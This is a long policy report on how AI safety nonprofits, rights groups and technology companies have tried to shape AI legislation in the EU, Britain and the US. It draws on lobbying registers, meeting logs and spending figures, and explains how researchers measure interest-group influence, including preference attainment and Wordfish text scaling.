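# How safety nonprofits and industry have shaped AI rules in the EU, the UK and the US

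## Who tries to shape AI rules, and where the rules are made

Governments began writing laws specifically for artificial intelligence (AI) in the early 2020s. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the first broad one in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024 as the AI Act. Britain has mostly left AI to its existing regulators. In the United States, states acted before Congress. California and New York now have laws for frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three competing federal regimes.

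Companies and nonprofits have tried to influence all of these texts. Companies do this with any law that costs them money. Some of the most active nonprofits got involved because they feared that AI could kill very large numbers of people or slip out of human control. Critics blame these groups for pulling the rules towards remote dangers, while admirers credit them with getting the gravest dangers into law at all. Both views assume, and need evidence, that the groups changed the rules.

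### The three camps

A safety nonprofit is a nonprofit mainly concerned with catastrophic risk from advanced AI, meaning very large-scale harm such as mass deaths from AI-assisted weapons or loss of human control over AI. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety are probably the best known, and the Alliance for Secure AI is newer. While the AI Act was still a proposal, the Future of Life Institute ran a website about it, where it described itself as "working to reduce large-scale, extreme risks from transformative technologies" and said it worked closely with leading AI developers on its policy positions. When a company and a safety nonprofit ask for the same thing, they may therefore have developed the position together.

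A letter that twenty organisations sent to the leaders of the US Senate on 16 September 2026 gives a fair idea of what these groups want. It was published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group (ARI, 2026). The signatories wanted binding safety standards set by the government rather than by companies, compulsory independent audits of advanced models, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws than Congress does. The last demand concerns preemption, where a higher-level law overrides lower-level ones. Preemption can lead a safety nonprofit to object to a bill it otherwise likes. In June 2026 a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted state AI laws for three years. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its attention to catastrophic risk but opposed the preemption clause, as Roll Call (2026) reported.

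A rights group is a nonprofit concerned mainly with discrimination, privacy, labour, consumer harm or corporate power. Examples include Article 19, which defends free expression; European Digital Rights, a Brussels network of digital rights organisations; and the AI Now Institute, a New York research institute critical of the tech industry. These groups tend to focus on systems already in use. They ask who may scan faces in public, what an employer's or a welfare office's software may decide, and whether the people affected can find out and complain. Access to companies' documentation is important to them because, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, they cannot audit high-risk systems independently without it.

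Industry means the companies that build or deploy AI, their investors and their trade associations. It includes OpenAI, Google and Meta, as well as European manufacturers that put someone else's model into their products. Industry commonly asks for later deadlines, voluntary commitments instead of duties and, in the US, a single federal rulebook. Companies disagree, though, and their requests change. In 2023 OpenAI publicly supported licences for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an overview by CSIS, a Washington think tank. In 2025, when the EU published guidance for the makers of such models, the heads of leading European companies asked for a two-year halt and Meta declined to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, as did Google, which complained that the guidance risked slowing AI in Europe. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025)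 describes these positions.

### Where the camps cross

The 2026 debate over slowing down AI shows why the groups trying to shape AI rules do not divide neatly into two sides. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A House bill that followed, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have a federal centre track how far AI systems carry out the research that produces later ones. The office of Rep. Whitesides, one of the bill's backers, describes it as a direct response to the companies' employees.

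By mid-September the heads of major developers were calling for a "pause". Fight for the Future, a digital rights group known for its campaigns against AI surveillance, responded with *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Its director, Evan Greer, wrote that nobody could trust these executives to regulate themselves, but that everyone should believe them about the danger. Two days later Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and Common Cause joined the Future of Life Institute in signing the Senate letter, endorsing its claim that the most advanced AI carries "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks".

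Others drew the opposite lesson. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and long-standing critic of the industry, called the companies' stance "a ploy for regulatory capture" in an interview with Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. Regulatory capture means steering regulation away from the public interest and towards the interest of a regulated industry or other special interest. In November the AI Now Institute publicised its chief AI scientist's distinction between real safety concerns and "unsubstantiated extinction claims". Rights groups had made a similar complaint in October 2023, in Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*. Its more than 100 signatories, including Article 19, Amnesty International and several trade union bodies, told the British prime minister that his AI summit dwelt on speculative dangers while the workers and communities already affected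 by AI had little say.

People disagree about whether catastrophic risk is real enough to legislate for, and also about who gains from such legislation. A company can sincerely fear its own product and still prefer rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Greer and Gebru seem to share the suspicion about motives but disagree about the danger. The suspicion also exists on the right. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to advocate strong AI guardrails, the Republican congressman Thomas Massie retorted that tech executives write the laws that regulate them.

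### How the EU makes a rule

In nearly all cases, only the Commission can propose an EU law. It usually publishes a policy paper first and invites written comments, and its officials meet interested groups. The proposal then needs the agreement of both the European Parliament, whose members are elected by voters, and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the national governments. Any member of Parliament can propose amendments, and members proposed more than 3,000 to the AI Act. An outside group can therefore draft the wording it wants and look for one member willing to submit it. The Council is harder to reach because national officials work through the text in closed meetings, so outside groups have to approach ministries in 27 capitals.

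Once Parliament and Council each have a position, their negotiators settle the differences in trilogues, which are closed three-way talks with the Commission. The AI Act's trilogues ran from June to December 2023. Outsiders see the changing drafts mainly through leaks, so a group that knows a negotiator has an advantage that does not appear in consultation records.

Implementing texts supply much of the detail after the final votes. Technical standards bodies write some of these texts, and company engineers do much of the work. The Act also called for a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the EU's term for models usable for many tasks, such as the model behind a chatbot. Independent experts led the drafting for almost a year. The code is not binding, and a company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act but may show that it does so in some other way. Chatham House notes that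 some civil society groups accused the drafters and the Commission's AI Office of favouring US tech companies, while others found the process inclusive but too fast and too technical to follow. Companies and nonprofits that did not influence the Act in Parliament have another chance to shape the rules at this stage. That chance is valuable because, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) judges, the Act puts "unusually strong weight" on industry's own instruments.

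### How Britain makes a rule

A British minister who wants a law often begins with a white paper, which sets out the policy, and a consultation, which invites comments on it. The department publishes a response, government lawyers draft a bill, and the bill goes through the House of Commons and the House of Lords. Outsiders can answer the consultation, send evidence to parliamentary committees, persuade a member of either House to propose an amendment, or talk to ministers and their advisers. Because the government normally has a majority in the Commons, outsiders tend to have more influence early in the process.

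Britain has barely moved past the early stages of making AI rules. The white paper of March 2023 asked existing regulators to apply a set of shared principles and proposed no new AI statute. The government that took office in 2024 said it would seek a law for the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed one. Britain's best-known step was the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Attendance was by invitation, so officials controlled who got in. The UK government's official summary, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), records that civil society took part alongside governments, companies and academics. The signatories of the letter to Sunak called civil society's part "selective and limited", and both descriptions may well be accurate.

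### How the United States makes a rule

In Congress, a member introduces a bill, a committee takes it up or ignores it, both chambers must pass the same text, and the president signs or vetoes it. Most bills stall. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

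Outside groups get much of their useful access before a bill is final, when sponsors circulate an outline or a discussion draft. Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that her side worked through the criticisms of Public Knowledge, a consumer-oriented tech policy group that now supports the bill. Don Beyer, a sponsor of the rival SAFE AI Act, said in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that he and his colleagues were still seeking input from "experts and safety leaders". Sponsors have good reason to advertise such help, so their statements are weak evidence of how much it changed the bills.

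US federal agencies turn broad statutes into specific rules. An agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may comment, and the agency must consider the comments before it issues the final version. Agencies also issue requests for information without proposing a rule. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, found 40 AI-related proposals and requests from ten agencies that had led to a government response, and gathered 13,698 comments on them. They had to file freedom-of-information requests for 146 comments that the agencies had not published. The responses they describe are guidance documents, white papers and reports, so a comment that persuaded an official may not have changed any binding rule.

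A president can also act alone, by an executive order directing federal agencies. No law requires public comment on such an order, and a group without contacts in the White House has few ways to influence it. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. In August 2026, five Democratic senators complained that the standards behind the administration's reviews were opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

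State legislatures pass their own laws and governors sign or veto them, so outside groups can lobby both. In California, an outside organisation can also act as a bill's official sponsor and often helps to write it. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) attributes the veto of California's 2024 AI safety bill, SB 1047, to intense company lobbying, but Governor Gavin Newsom said he vetoed it because it singled out the largest and most expensive models without regard to how people used them. Neither his veto message nor the lobbying alone proves his motive.

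### The rules in question

- April 2021: the European Commission proposes the AI Act.
- March 2023: the UK government publishes its AI white paper.
- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which makes developers of the most powerful models report safety tests; President Trump revokes it in January 2025.
- June 2024: the EU's Parliament and Council sign the AI Act, which enters into force in August.
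- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- July 2025: the US Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- July 2025: the EU publishes the code of practice for general-purpose AI models.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a narrower law on frontier models.
- September 2025: Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduce a bill for compulsory federal testing of the most powerful models.
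- November 2025: the Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus, which would delay key parts of the AI Act.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act on frontier models.
- June 2026: House members release a draft of the Great American AI Act.
- July 2026: Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduce the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan revises in November.
- 2 December 2026: House members from both parties release the text of the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft.
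- 3 December 2026: Senator Adam Schiff introduces the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.

The December texts will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Their sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control, so the wording could still change.

One clause in the SAFE AI draft shows how hard it is to credit any one group for a rule. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, require companies to keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 call for a six-month pause may have influenced the clause. But more than 1,300 company employees also asked for ways to pace development in July 2026, and a run of incidents with AI agents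 that summer had separately alarmed lawmakers.

*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a Future of Privacy Forum analysis, compares the June 2026 federal draft with the California and New York laws. One of the few notable differences is that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk does not require the harm to come from a "single incident". If federal drafters start from state law, the people who shaped a federal clause may have done so in Sacramento or Albany a year or more earlier.

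Researchers can therefore use the records to check, one provision at a time, which clauses would read differently if the safety nonprofits had been absent. The broader question of which camp won is unproductive.

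## What lobbying registers and meeting logs record

Official lobbying registers and meeting logs help researchers check whether a group worked on a clause before crediting the group with it. A register lists organisations that lobby, along with some of their spending, staff or subjects. A meeting log shows whom ministers, commissioners or legislators met, and on what subject. Each government decides who must appear in these records and what they must declare, so the entries can look contradictory. The Future of Life Institute declared almost €450,000 of lobbying to the EU for 2024 and €0 to Germany for 2025, and both entries may be correct.

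### The EU Transparency Register

The European Parliament, the Council and the Commission share one register. Its rules are in the European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021), which binds the three institutions but not lobbyists. Lobbyists register because the institutions require it for certain kinds of access, such as meetings with senior Commission officials. The agreement's broad definition of lobbying includes open letters, commissioned research, draft amendments and publicity campaigns that aim to influence EU policy. The agreement exempts people acting in a strictly personal capacity and anyone answering an EU official's specific request for data or expertise. Advice that a safety researcher or company engineer gives at an official's request may therefore not appear in the register.

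In the EU Transparency Register, a company or trade association estimates its yearly lobbying costs and picks a bracket, from under €10,000 to €10 million or more. The agreement governing the register sets no minimum spending for this disclosure, although *Big tech, banking, energy* (Soler, 2025) reported that only organisations spending over €1 million have to disclose a budget. Meta is in the top bracket, so its bracket would not change if it spent more.

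Organisations that declare themselves non-commercial have been exempt from giving a lobbying budget since 20 September 2021. They instead give their total budget, their main types of funding, and the contributor's name and the amount for any contribution that exceeds both €10,000 and a tenth of the total budget. ALTER-EU, a network that campaigns for lobbying transparency, complained to the Commission in 2022 that nobody could compare the budgets any more.

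LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), a copy of one entry in a watchdog database, shows the difficulty of measuring a nonprofit's lobbying. The Future Society, which works on AI governance, declared four people doing the equivalent of two full-time jobs on EU lobbying in 2023. It reported a total budget of €1.99 million but gave no figure for lobbying costs. The entry therefore doesn't show how much of the budget went to lobbying, and using either the full budget or zero would misstate it. The current rule does reveal a financial link between two groups with separate entries, which the old rule did not require them to disclose. The Future of Life Institute gave The Future Society €365,000 that year, about 18% of its budget.

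Non-commercial bodies can still voluntarily report their spending. The Future of Life Institute entered €446,619 for 2024 in a free-text box, covering salaries and a consultancy's fees, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute* (2026).

Nobody audits most of these numbers. Two watchdog groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained to the register's secretariat in 2025 about implausible entries, and the review led to changes worth €47.7 million. Most of the changes lowered the declared total, with €23.1 million in reductions and €22.2 million in entries that disappeared, against €2.45 million in additions. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) nevertheless stresses how much companies under-report. The secretariat can remove an organisation and bar it for up to two years, but it cannot impose fines.

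### Meeting logs in Brussels

Until December 2024, only European commissioners, their personal advisers and the heads of departments, about 400 people, had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. The European Commission then extended the duty to all its managers, bringing the total to about 1,500 people. *New data, more corporate access?* (Kergueno, 2025), an analysis for Transparency International's EU office, reports 5,813 meetings in about the first four months of the new Commission, compared with 2,183 in a similar period of the previous one.

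Most of that jump probably comes from the new rule. The AI Act's negotiators finished in December 2023, a year before the change, so counts of meetings on the Act leave out the middle-ranking officials who handled much of the text. Lobbying on the Digital Omnibus of November 2025 falls under the wider rule, so the higher count of meetings on it may not mean that lobbying increased.

A fairer comparison looks at officials of the same rank. The news service Table.media, cited by LobbyControl, looked only at commissioners' advisers and found that NGOs' share of their meetings fell from 22% in the 2019–2024 Commission to 16% in the current one. Kergueno (2026), in *Who really has the EU's ear?*, found the same 16% across all 27,523 meetings logged under the new Commission by late April 2026. These shares cover all policy areas, and "NGO" includes environmental and health groups as well as the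 handful that work on AI.

Raw counts also contain duplicates. The Future Society's entry lists seven high-level meetings, but two of them were almost certainly the same meeting. Both were on 24 August 2022 with the same adviser on the same subject, listed under different portfolios. Transparency International's database counts a meeting once for each organisation that attended, so a round table with ten companies adds ten to the total.

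Members of the European Parliament and their assistants must publish their meetings too, but they may still meet unregistered lobbyists. Kergueno found that only just over half of members enter organisations under their official register names, so nobody can reliably sort Parliament's meetings by type of lobbyist. Coverage is thinnest for the Council. The 2021 agreement lets each member state decide whether its diplomats in Brussels will require lobbyists to register.

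### Germany

Germany's register covers lobbying of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, and of the federal government. People must register if they lobby regularly or for a paying client, or if they make more than 30 contacts in three months. Since March 2024 they have also had to name the law or rule they want changed and upload their main position papers. Lobbyists must disclose more about what they want in this register than in any other discussed here.

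In June 2024, the Future of Life Institute gave its aim for the AI Act as the regulation of general-purpose AI models in its entry in the Bundestag's lobbying register, *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024). A year later it had rewritten the entry, now titled *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle* (2025), to ask that the EU's code of practice require testing by qualified and independent third parties. This later entry is useful because it gives a dated demand specific enough to compare with the final code. The first entry is weaker evidence because the EU had already signed the Act by late June 2024. Neither version includes a position paper.

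The spending figures are less informative. The Bundestag's *Future of Life Institute* (2026), the group's full entry for 2025, lists three lobbyists, €0 of spending and 0.00 full-time posts. The group described its work in Germany as occasional events and direct meetings with politicians. A few meetings could take so little staff time that it rounds down to zero, but they are unlikely to have cost nothing. There may also have been no meetings in 2025. By then, the only measure the group listed was a treaty on autonomous weapons.

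### The quarterly reports in Washington

Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a person counts as a lobbyist for a client if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. A lobbying firm must register a client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying. An organisation that employs its own lobbyists must register once it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. A chief executive who visits Washington for a day to meet senators normally falls below the 20% threshold and does not have to be listed as a lobbyist, and the same applies to research nonprofit staff who occasionally brief Congress.

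Registered lobbyists file a quarterly report on a form called LD-2. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June, a detailed example, lists seven lobbyists and about fifteen bills and budget measures under seven subject codes, from defence to health care. It also lists the bodies the company contacted, which were both houses of Congress, the White House Office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. Filers report a single total for all their lobbying, and they do not have to name the officials they met, date the meetings or give their position on a bill.

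The bills named on the form may not match the bills a filer lobbied on. Anthropic did not list that June's Great American AI Act, but it listed "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", which could cover it. One U.S. Senate *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed in April 2026, still lists the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023, which lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

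Safety nonprofits and industry can also list the same bills. Another *Lobbying Report* (2026), for January to March, comes from a team of six lobbyists that includes the former congressman Chris Stewart. Its subjects include "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence" and the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill. It also lists the Chip Security Act and the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, both of which Anthropic listed a quarter later. The forms don't show whether the two filers wanted the same outcome.

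Filers may also choose among three accounting methods. One uses the Act's definitions, and the other two use tax-law definitions, which include lobbying state governments and appealing to the public. Two organisations can therefore do the same work and report different sums.

In *Feeling the Elephant*, Hillier, who works at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub and so has some sympathy with the safety camp, tried to build a general picture from these reports. He downloaded the filings for one Congress and tried to sort them by type of organisation and by AI issue, but much of this failed because filings group many issues together. One filing shows that Microsoft paid the firm West Front Strategies $60,000 for the last quarter of 2024. A single entry covers AI, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy, government surveillance and the law on platforms' liability for users' posts, and further entries cover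 antitrust and patents. The form would look the same whether the three lobbyists spent the whole quarter on AI or made one phone call about it.

Keyword searches did not solve the problem. A search for "safety" returned filings about protecting children online as well as dangerous AI. Before mid-2025, almost none of the results for "preemption" were relevant, because banks had long used the word for their own disputes with the states. Hillier still concluded that the largest technology companies dominate the flow of information to Congress, and that venture capital firms and trade associations also lobby steadily. That may be right, but the number of filings is a poor measure of it, because every outside firm files separately for each client. A company that hires ten firms produces at least ten reports.

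Other analysts accept either an overcount or an undercount. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) counts the whole fee as AI lobbying whenever a filing mentions one of its search terms, which include "internet of things" and "robotics". For Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched for a narrower set of terms. They warn that they will have missed lobbyists who wrote "energy infrastructure" when referring to data centres.

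### California and Britain

California requires lobbyists, lobbying firms and the organisations that employ them to report quarterly to its Secretary of State. An organisation without a lobbyist must also report if it spends $5,000 or more in a quarter trying to influence state legislation or rules, including by paying for appeals that urge the public to contact legislators. Filers list the bills they lobbied on by number, which makes the reports more precise than many LD-2s. They do not have to give their position on a bill or divide the money among bills, so a company that lobbied on SB 53 and dozens of other measures would report one total. The legislature's committee analyses are often more useful, because they usually list the organisations that wrote in for and against a bill.

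Britain's register covers far fewer people. Parliament created it in 2014 for consultant lobbyists, who contact ministers or departments' top civil servants on behalf of paying clients. They list their clients every quarter, but not the fees or the subjects they lobbied on. Staff who lobby for their own company or nonprofit do not have to register. The register also excludes contacts with ordinary members of Parliament, special advisers (ministers' political aides) and most officials.

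British government departments separately publish quarterly lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, giving each organisation's name and the meeting's purpose, often in only a few words. They publish similar lists for their most senior officials. The lists for special advisers have generally covered little beyond meetings with senior media figures, so an adviser could meet a safety nonprofit or an AI company every week without the meetings being listed. These lists are still the main official evidence of who met ministers about AI.

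### The newest spending figures

The American figures are the most recent. Meta, which spends the most among the big technology firms, reported $5.9 million for July to September 2026 (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI spend less, but their spending has grown much faster. In the first quarter of 2025 Anthropic reported $360,000 and OpenAI $560,000. A year later they reported $1.6 million and $1 million (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic reported nearly $2 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, and Anthropic had already spent more that year than the $3.1 million it reported for all of 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). The Financial Times' half-year totals, as reported in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger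 på lobbyvirksomhet*, are consistent with these figures.

The Future of Life Institute has lobbied in Washington through the law firm Dentons, and its filings total about $450,000 through March 2026, according to congress.wiki. That total appears to cover at least five years, since the bills listed in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* go back to a spending law of December 2020. Meta spent as much on lobbying in about a week in the spring of 2026. The Center for AI Policy, a smaller safety nonprofit that lobbied with its own staff, spent $77,591 in the first quarter of 2025 and $74,165 in the second, according to Legis1.

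| Filer | Period | Reported US federal lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | January–June 2026 | $13.1 million | Axios |
| Google | January–June 2026 | about $6.5 million | Digi.no |
| Microsoft | January–June 2026 | about $5 million | Digi.no |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | $3.53 million | Digi.no |
| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | $2.22 million | Digi.no |
| Center for AI Policy | January–June 2025 | $0.15 million | Legis1 |
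| Future of Life Institute, through Dentons | all filings to March 2026 | about $0.45 million | congress.wiki |

Published lobbying totals need checking because they can be attributed to the wrong period. The subheading of Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives $41.8 million as the spending of 11 companies and their trade associations between April and June, but the body of the article shows that the sum covers January to June. The second-quarter amounts it lists total only about $21.5 million, and Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) had already put first-quarter spending at $20 million. Readers who relied on the subheading would think the rate of spending was about twice as high as it was.

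Analysts also add up the same filings differently. For the second quarter, Issue One reports $5.3 million in lobbying spending for Alphabet, Google's parent company, while Axios reports $3.57 million for Google. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts combined third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 23% from the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures add up to $4.4 million. Such a gap can arise when analysts add outside firms' reports to those of the companies that hired them. This counts the fees twice, because a company with its own lobbyists already includes those fees in its total.

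Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reported that outside firms across the whole field received almost $130 million in 2025 for work related to AI. The total is inflated by fees for other work in the same filings, but it also leaves out companies' in-house lobbyists.

LobbyControl found that 173 companies and trade associations had plausibly declared €1 million or more in EU lobbying spending as of May 2026, for a total of €381.75 million a year. The 23 in the technology sector declared €73 million, up 57.8% since 2020. Meta declared at least €10 million, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. These are low estimates of the declared sums because LobbyControl used the bottom of each bracket, but they cover data protection, competition and every other EU subject as well as AI. The Future of Life Institute's €446,619 is a precise figure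 for a single year, and the group works mostly on AI, so a ratio between its figure and the companies' would be misleading.

The best available full-year ratio of industry to other AI lobbying comes from 2025 filings with the US House of Representatives. Tanglis and O'Grady counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client that reported work on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 pairings and everyone else for 1,094, or about 4.6 to 1. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once counts as much as one who worked on nothing else, so the ratio does not measure money or hours. The 1,094 pairings also greatly overstate the safety nonprofits' numbers, because they include universities, trade unions and rights groups.

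The ratio does not show what either side asked for. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", but POGO's article notes that some companies favour more oversight. The LD-2 form has no space for a company to state that position.

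## How to tell influence from agreement

Lobbying budgets and meeting logs show that a group tried to change a rule, or had the chance to, but the official may have done what she was already planning to do. Political scientists therefore reserve the word "influence" for cases where a group's wishes helped to cause the outcome. If a safety nonprofit asks for compulsory incident reporting and the minister already favoured it, the nonprofit gets the law it wanted without having influenced it.

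### What money and access can show

In Washington, money predicts lobbying success only weakly. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) studied 98 issues there and found that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, and that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successes and failures. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), an earlier paper from the same project, suggests why. Businesses were much richer than citizen groups overall, but on any single issue the two sides tended to have similar resources, because poorer groups often had rich allies. Donors also tend to give campaign money to legislators who already agree with them, so a friendly vote after a donation doesn't show that the donation changed the vote.

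Leech and colleagues describe a campaign to abolish a 3% federal tax on phone bills, which Congress had created to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups, including consumer groups, backed repeal, and nobody organised against it. The House passed the repeal bill in May 2000 with two votes against. But Senate leaders had other priorities, and by the next Congress the budget surplus that had made repeal affordable was gone. If the Senate had moved slightly faster, the same lobbyists might have won and looked very powerful.

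Money can still matter. Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues argue that businesses can get what they want when nobody opposes them, or when their opponents cannot contest every issue. This could easily happen with AI rules, which are technical and pass through more committees than most nonprofits can follow. In another major US study, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded that affluent people and business groups affect policy far more than average citizens do. Researchers reach different conclusions about influence partly because they measure it differently (Sunlight Foundation, *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox*, 2014).

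### Measuring who got closer to their wish

The most common method today is preference attainment, which measures how close a final rule came to what a group had asked for. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, sets out its strengths and weaknesses. He describes a study by Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz of 15 proposals from the European Commission. For each group, they measured the distance between its ideal position and the lead ministry's initial position, then subtracted the distance between its ideal position and the final national position. In general form:

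gain = |baseline − wish| − |outcome − wish|

The baseline is the rule or draft rule at the starting point. The vertical bars mean distance regardless of direction. A positive gain means the rule ended up closer to what the group wanted than it was at the start.

An invented audit rule shows how this works. Suppose a scale runs from 0 to 4:

- 0: AI companies have no duty to test their models.
- 1: They must test their models and keep the results.
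- 2: They must give the results to a regulator.
- 3: They must hire an independent auditor within a year of release.
- 4: They must pass an independent audit before release.

The draft bill is at 3 and the final law is at 2. A nonprofit wants 4, one company wants 1 and a trade association wants 0.

| Group | Wish | Gain against no law (baseline 0) | Gain against the draft bill (baseline 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
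| Nonprofit | 4 | 4 − 2 = +2 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Company | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 − 1 = +1 |
| Trade association | 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 3 − 2 = +1 |

The nonprofit won and the trade association lost if the law is compared with having no law, but the result is reversed if it is compared with the draft bill. The law and what each group wanted are the same in both comparisons, so the choice of baseline decides who won, and both groups could truthfully claim a victory.

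*Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall, 2014) found a similar sensitivity when it compared measures of success using simulations and new data on EU lobbying. The results depended on whether a measure included a reversion point, the rule that applies if no new law passes. How the measure included it mattered much less.

Neither baseline in the example isolates influence. If the nonprofit helped write the draft, measuring from the draft leaves out its biggest success. Suppose instead that the trade association was close to getting the bill cut to 1, and the nonprofit's lobbying stopped the fall at 2. The nonprofit would then have gained 3 − 2 = +1, although the law moved away from what it wanted after the draft came out. Dür calls this kind of contest counteractive lobbying. Measuring the nonprofit's influence in such a contest requires knowing where the law would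 have ended up without it, which nobody can observe.

Researchers also can't be sure what a group wants, because lobbyists may ask for more than they expect to get. Suppose a nonprofit publicly asks for 4 on a policy scale, the draft is at 3 and the final rule is at 2. A researcher who used only the public position would record a loss of 1 point, because the rule moved further from 4. But if the nonprofit asked for 4 as an opening bid and would have been content with 2 all along, it gained 1 point.

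Dividing a law into separate issues and counting a group's successes can also mislead. In Dür's example, a group that succeeds on 20% of the issues looks weak, but those may be the only ones it cared about.

Researchers can apply preference attainment to many laws at once, and they can pick up influence that groups exercised in secret, since its effects should appear in the final text. But the method is likely to overstate influence, because agreement that has nothing to do with lobbying also appears there. According to LSE's *Contrary to popular opinion business actors are less successful than citizen groups* (2015), 65% of citizen groups "won" on the EU proposals they lobbied on and 12% "lost", a better record than that of business. Citizen groups may be good lobbyists, but if the baseline is the law before the proposal, groups that want regulation will also tend to score well whenever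 the EU decides to regulate, whoever persuaded it.

### Comparing submissions with the legal text

Preference attainment requires someone to place each group and each draft on a scale. Klüver (2009), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence Using Quantitative Text Analysis*, proposed letting a computer do this from the documents themselves. One program she tested, Wordfish, uses only the number of times each word appears in each document. It assumes that the count of word *j* in document *i* follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with this average:

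λ = exp(α + ψ + β × ω)

Here α adjusts for the length of the document and ψ for how common the word is. β is how strongly the word separates the two ends of the scale, and ω is the document's position on it. The program estimates all four from the word counts, so nobody has to score a document by hand first.

The European Commission's online consultations suit this approach because each stage leaves a text to compare. The conference paper *Interest group influence on EU policy-making* (Klüver, 2009) compared the positions in the consultation paper, the replies and the proposal. It counted a group as successful if the Commission had moved toward its position. In preliminary results for 15 proposals, the success rate was 52.4% for groups that represent a section of society, such as farmers or chemical companies, and 50.0% for groups that defend a cause, such as consumer protection. The difference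 was not statistically significant.

This measure counts every group on the side the Commission moved towards as a winner, including any the Commission ignored. Klüver acknowledges the problem and describes success as "the sum of influence and luck". In her later book, which covers 56 issues and more than 2,500 groups, she credits outcomes to "lobbying coalitions", meaning all the groups that want the same result, whether or not they work together. That is reasonable for comparing the two sides of a dispute, but it doesn't help decide whether the Future of Life Institute or a rights group on the same side mattered more.

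Voltolini (2013), in *Book Review*, adds that the book leaves out groups that lobby without answering consultations, and that it cannot show how successful groups got their way. The technique is also disputed. Bunea and Ibenskas (2015), in *Quantitative text analysis and the study of EU lobbying and interest groups*, found that the documents groups send to the Commission fit its assumptions poorly. Klüver (2015), in *The promises of quantitative text analysis in interest group research*, defended it. One difficulty is that "we support compulsory independent audits" and "we oppose compulsory independent audits" differ by a single word, so Wordfish can tell their writers apart only if the rest of their vocabulary differs too.

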